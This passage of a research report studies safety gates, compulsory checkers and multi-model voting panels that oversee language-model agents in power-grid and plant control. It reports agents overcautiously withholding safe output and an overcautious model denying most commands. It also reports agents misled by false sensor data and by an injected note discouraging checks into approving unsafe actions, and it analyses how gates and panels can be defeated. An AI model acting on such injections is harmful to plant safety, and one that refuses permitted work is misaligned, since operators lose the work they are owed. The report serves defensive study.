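| False solar data | 29 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| False solar data and an injected note | 29 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 29 |
| Wrong phase record | 13 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 1 of 23 | 0 of 23 |

The note was a prompt injection that discouraged checking. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading any meter. Sonnet read twelve meters before approving one, but all twelve were at the installations making the request, and the twin had predicted the largest rise elsewhere. Reading an independent meter is not enough if it is in the wrong place, which is a good reason for the gate to choose the meters instead of the agent.

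Adding checking rules to the prompt had mixed effects. The note no longer led any model to a violation. Under wrong phase records, violations fell from 4 to 1 for Haiku but rose from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus. The rules may have done harm, though the numbers are too small to show it. Rules short enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests, and every one of these approvals had passed the rules as written.

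The three models caused eight violations in the table, and the improved gate would have blocked seven of them. The agents were more cautious than necessary. When the data were genuine and the request was safe, they released only 68% to 76% of the requested output, while the trusting script with the improved gate released 96%.

The results for current models are encouraging, but the tools made checking easy. An agent in a real plant might have no labels showing where its data came from and no list of independent instruments. The attackers also adapted only to the gate's rules, not to the agents' habits.

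### Making the check compulsory

If agents usually check but sometimes don't, forcing them to check should help. Qianxue Xia tested this by turning the improved gate into a tool that Haiku and Sonnet could call. In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the agent approved. In the compulsory version, it carried out only the exact action that the tool had accepted. Both versions used the same cases, including 164 unsafe requests.

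| | Used the checker, voluntary | Violations, voluntary | Violations, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% of episodes | 10 | 12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 11 | 14 |
| Script that never calls the checker | 0% | 72 | 0 |

Requiring the two models to use the checker didn't reduce violations, and the small increases are consistent with chance. The agents were already using it almost every time. The remaining violations were ones the checker missed, nearly all because the phase records were wrong. One other violation came from an agent's trial step, which briefly pushed the voltage 0.01% over the limit.

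The checker wrongly accepted 44 of 135 unsafe requests when it tried a quarter of the requested action, but only 1 of 119 when it tried half. A larger trial produces a larger discrepancy, which is easier to distinguish from the meters' noise, but it is also more likely to cross the limit during the test. Better records or more precise readings would probably prevent more violations here than stricter enforcement.

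Making the check mandatory removed all 72 of the script's violations, but it also blocked every safe release, because the script never asked for a check. The requirement is useful because an owner can't be sure that the next model, or the same model after a more persuasive injection, will keep calling an optional tool. The requirement reduced the safe output released by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, and neither change was statistically significant.

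### Tests on process plants and machines

The problem extends to water treatment. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulated the step that adds fluoride to drinking water and showed that an attacker who alters both the sensor and the control signals can change the process without being detected. Some detectors performed better than others. The study did not include language models.

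No published test seems to have given language-model agents and their gate the same false readings on a chemical plant. *OperAItor* comes close. In 5 of its 20 scenarios, a fault makes a pressure sensor on the simulated reactor read 1.2 bar low. If nobody intervenes and nothing else fails, a high liquid level in the distillation section, far from the bad sensor, stops the plant about three hours later. The false reading can mislead the controllers and the agents, but it doesn't affect the digital twin or the interlocks. The twin, which checks the agents' actions, starts from an exact copy of the plant's true state, and the interlocks also use true values.

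Another of its checks requires agents to cite evidence from a tamper-evident log of measurements. The log prevents an agent from inventing a reading or changing one afterwards, but it would record a false reading from the sensor in the same way as a true one.

Some security tests also protect the gate's evidence from tampering. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker rewrite a single grid agent's instructions and add text to everything the agent observes, but the gate tests each action on a trusted copy of the simulated grid. This is a fair test of whether a gate can contain a misled agent, but it can't show what happens when the gate is misled too.

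The water-treatment experiment by Gopali and colleagues fed disturbed readings to the whole system. Of its 15 trials, five imitated a sudden process failure, five a slowly drifting sensor and five a noisy one. The software predicted the tank's level from these readings and judged the proposed interventions against the same prediction. In the ten trials with sensor trouble, the real water level may not have risen. Some of the breaches that the system counted as prevented may therefore have existed only in the data, in which case draining the tank would have been a mistake.

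A machine's history can serve as a second source of evidence when no other instrument is available. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses it to protect a single maintenance agent working with simulated aircraft-engine data. A prediction model estimates how many operating cycles an engine has left, and the agent decides how urgently it needs maintenance. Because wear doesn't reverse, an engine that had 40 cycles left five cycles ago should have about 35 now. The gate would therefore refuse an estimate of 90 and call a person.

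With this check and a second one on the agent's decision, attacks with false sensor data succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 54% when the only defence was a protective prompt. When there was no attack, the history check sent 2.7% of the estimates to a person. It did better than a fixed range of plausible values, which can't catch a failing engine that appears healthy, because a long remaining life is normal for other engines.

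The method needs accurate past readings and a quantity that can change only in known ways. The heated tank's temperature can go up or down, so the equivalent check would be on how fast it changes. At full power the tank warms by 0.7 °C a minute, so a jump of 10 °C in one minute can't be real. The check would miss a thermometer that drifted by 10 °C over a week.

### From one agent to a crew

The feeder experiments used single agents, and the nuclear crew in NRT-Bench had correct instruments throughout, so we can only infer how a whole crew would respond to false measurements.

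The results for the gates carry over most directly to teams, because each gate's decision did not depend on who sent the request. A crew of five that submitted an unsafe request would get the same decision as a single agent that submitted it. On this feeder, under the main attack, the ordinary gate would approve about 95% of such requests.

A crew's decision to submit the request depends on what its members can read. If five agents each had their own thermometer, and each thermometer was independently wrong one time in ten, all five agents would be misled once in 100,000 times. If they shared one such thermometer, they would all be misled one time in ten, as often as a single agent, and their agreement would add confidence but no information about the temperature.

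In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) measured this false confidence with language-model agents that extracted figures from synthetic documents. A program combined their reports as if each were independent evidence and gave a range for the true value. With one report from one document, the range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the range was so narrow that it contained the true value only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when the reports came from 16 separate documents.

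Discussion and review can't fully correct this if the reviewer relies on the same sources. Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, gave five analyst agents a feed of individually true social-media posts that an attacker had selected and arranged to suggest a rumour. The agents still accepted the rumour more than half the time after a majority vote, or after a judge had reviewed their reports together with the original feed. Falsified measurements differ from these posts in leaving less to interpret, but a reviewing agent in a plant would be in the judge's position if it read the same database as the other agents.

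A team could do better than this if one agent had a separate instrument. The Claude agents succeeded because a single agent could see the request, the estimate and the meters together. Dividing the roles could prevent that comparison, because the agent with the meter would have to know which request was pending, read the meter in the right place, and get its objection to the agent that decides. If no role included the meter, no agent would make the comparison.

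Relying on one such agent also creates a weak point, because an injected note that discourages checking would need to reach only the agent responsible for the meter. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that groups of agents could combine their separate evidence when all of them were honest, but that one deceptive agent holding a key piece did substantial damage. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less likely to agree on the false answer, but moved them towards uncertainty rather than the right answer. In a plant, uncertainty can still be useful if it makes the crew wait or call an operator.

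A plant owner with one spare instrument should therefore probably connect it to the gate first and to the crew second. The heated tank already has a suitable instrument, the safety system's thermometer. If the gate received a read-only copy of that thermometer's reading, it would add the predicted rise of 4 degrees to 80 °C, instead of to the 70 °C shown to the agents, and reject the request.

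## Crews built from different models

A second thermometer protects the gate because an attacker who falsifies one instrument hasn't necessarily falsified the other. Several research groups propose the same defence against persuasion, with language models in place of thermometers. Before an action reaches the plant, a panel of different models must approve it unanimously, so an attacker has to deceive every one. If each of four models approved a harmful action one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would approve it one time in 10,000. (A false reading that they all share would still mislead the whole panel.)

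*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) points out that existing protocols for making several machines agree ensure that every machine carries out the same command, even if the command deletes all the backups. A panel of models, by contrast, has to judge whether the command is safe.

### Overlap in the NRT-Bench replay

The main evidence for such panels in plant supervision comes from the replayed attacks in NRT-Bench. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini in 17 of the 149 sessions, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 13, Gemma 4 in 18 and Qwen3.5 in 17. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, and none succeeded against all four. Lee and colleagues call the failures "nearly disjoint" and conclude that combining different models is the most promising way to reduce the risk further, though they did not test a mixed crew.

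Four models that fail independently would produce a similar pattern. At the measured rates, the expected number of sessions that defeat at least one model is

149 × [1 − (132/149) × (136/149) × (131/149) × (132/149)] ≈ 55

Each numerator is the number of sessions that the model survived. The same calculation gives the rest of the table, and the observed counts follow from the paper's figures for unique and shared failures.

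| Models defeated by the same session | Observed | Expected if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
| Two | 11 | 8.4 |
| Three | 2 | 0.7 |
| Four | 0 | 0.02 |

At least one of the four models failed in 50 of the 149 sessions. That total would have been 65, the sum of the models' losses, if no two models had failed in the same session, and only 18 if they had all been vulnerable to the same attacks. If each model's losses were scattered at random over the sessions, the expected total would be 55, and it would usually fall between 50 and 60. The models therefore shared slightly more failures than expected by chance, perhaps because some of the recorded attacks were stronger than others.

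The zero in the last row is very weak evidence about how often attacks defeat all four models. Even if such attacks were fifty times as common as independence predicts, a replay of this size would include only about one on average, and would include none more than a third of the time.

Lee and colleagues also note that each of the four models did worst against a different one of the attackers' nine goals. This would happen 46% of the time if each model's worst goal were drawn at random, so it isn't strong evidence of complementary strengths either.

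NRT-Bench ran each model only once, so its results can't distinguish luck from real differences between models. A second replay against the same model would help. If GPT-5.4 mini's losses were mostly luck, two replays against it would share only about two of their 17 losses, and four replays would produce a table much like the one above, even though the model was the same each time. If it lost the same 17 sessions each time, the differences between the models would be real. Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that models can differ in this way, since successful attacks usually worked again on the same model but seldom on others. This matters for cost as well as safety, because if luck explains most of the pattern, four copies of one model might do as well as four different models.

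### From surviving a session to vetoing an action

Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel that had to approve every action unanimously would have blocked the harmful actions in all 50 sessions, for an attack success rate of 0%. They call this an idealised upper bound on the benefit, but two gaps in the reasoning make even that bound doubtful.

A crew may have survived a session because no agent proposed the harmful action, rather than because the crew vetoed it. Every crew received the same messages from the attacker, but their discussions differed. Suppose the messages led the GPT crew to open a relief valve, while the Gemma crew spent the session discussing a pump. Gemma's survival shows that these messages didn't lead it to propose opening the valve, but not how it would vote on a request to open it, especially if another agent confidently justified the request.

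The other gap is that a plant can lose a safety function because a needed action comes too late or not at all. In the 94 of the 149 sessions that include the coolant leak, that action is injecting cooling water. Like a gate, a panel can't help if the crew never requests the injection. The panel could also cause the loss itself, because a single refusal blocks the injection.

An attacker who wants to block the water therefore needs to deceive only one member. If such attacks succeeded against the four models in the same pattern as the replayed ones, they would defeat the panel in 50 of 149 sessions, or 34%. Based on the same data as the 0% figure, the panel would then be about three times as vulnerable as a single model. Lee and colleagues warn that an attacker could target the weakest member. Under a unanimity rule, that helps only an attacker who wants a refusal, because getting a harmful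 action approved requires deceiving every member, including the most resistant.

The number of sessions also limits the claim. After zero losses in 149 sessions, the true loss rate could still be as high as 2%, using the usual 95% upper limit of 3 divided by the number of trials. If failures were independent, the rate would be about 0.014%, and confirming a rate that low would take some 22,000 sessions without a loss. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for conventional software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

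### The price of unanimity

A unanimous panel also refuses more good actions. If each of n members wrongly refuses a share r of them, independently of the others, the panel refuses

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If any member can veto an action and each independently rejects 5% of valid actions, a four-member panel rejects 18.5% of them. A recovery that needs five approved actions in a row would pass at the first attempt only 36% of the time, compared with 77% for a single model. One overcautious member can make the panel useless. The Llama model that denied 94% of test commands in Taukoor and colleagues' audit would have blocked nearly every action.

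Requiring fewer votes may be a better compromise. The table assumes that each model independently approves 10% of harmful actions and refuses 5% of good ones.

| Approvals needed | Harmful actions approved | Good actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 10% | 5% |
| 2 of 4 | 5.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.01% | 18.5% |

Requiring three votes out of four would do better than a single model on both rates. But if the four models always made the same mistakes, every row would show 10% and 5%, and the panel would add only cost and delay.

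The members also have to vote before they discuss. According to *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), if five members first average their opinions, requiring all five votes works like requiring three. With the 10% rate above, the share of harmful actions that pass would rise from 0.001% to 0.9%. The paper adds that real debate can be even worse, because models defer to one another.

### Programs that failed together

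Engineers tried the same idea on conventional software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system compares or votes on the outputs. Swedish State Railways used two such programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the results differed. The two programs were in effect a panel that had to be unanimous. This suited the railway because stopping the trains is safe, but a plant with a leaking reactor has no equally safe default.

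The very high reliability expected of the method depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 that independence predicts, and on two inputs eight versions failed.

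The students hadn't copied from each other, and every shared fault that the researchers had analysed by then appeared at both universities. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, several programmers forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and two separately written programs each fail on half of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs, but here both fail on 2.5%.

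Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programs came from a casual class project. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and reported that their own study had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults discovered before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA group had never published a test of independence. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs developed with a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics had worked on that study, and it reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's.

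Their reply seems right on the narrow question of independence, but voting can still be useful, which they never denied. In their own data, voting among three versions reduced the average failure rate from 700 per million inputs to 40. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated it by a factor of almost 40.

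### Correlated errors in language models

Language models have more in common than students at two universities, because developers train them on much of the same text. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The 48 accepted programs came from five agent systems and were written in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake, which appeared in programs by different companies' agents and in all three languages.

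Majority voting among three of these programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and Ron and colleagues consider the method useful. Much of the reduction comes from outvoting one very bad program, without which the average for single programs would have been about 173. When two programs in a trio shared the common mistake, the majority vote produced the same mistake.

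Nogueira (not the Nogueira of the dairy-barn test), Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much mixing models helps in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and 66% of the pairs of programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the share was 72%. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement expected if their failures were independent, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so giving one model five different role prompts is probably a poor substitute for using five models.

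The same pattern appears outside programming. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time. The cited paper, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. A plant owner who picks the four best models may therefore get less diversity than one who picks four mediocre ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

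*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested a unanimous panel, though not on plant actions. Four models judged whether a fixed procedure could check a given rule, and the panel accepted a rule only if all four classified it as checkable. This kept the rate of the most dangerous error, classifying a rule as checkable when it wasn't, to 1–3%. The best single model did about as well, but nobody could have picked it in advance, because a model that was cautious on one set of rules made the most such errors on another. This is a good reason to use a panel even when the models' errors are correlated. However, the models shared a bias on rules for AI agents, and 17% of the rules that all four accepted there were not checkable. Adding a newer fifth model changed nothing, because it accepted rules more readily than the others.

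Nearly all of these studies measure ordinary mistakes, and resistance to attack may be less correlated across models. The low transfer rate that Jain and colleagues found suggests this, but their attacker wrote its messages for one model at a time. An attacker facing a panel would look for messages that work on every member. A proper test would let the attacker adapt to the panel, show each member the same requested action, and count both the harmful actions approved and the needed actions refused. It should also include a panel of four copies of one model, to show whether using different models makes any difference.
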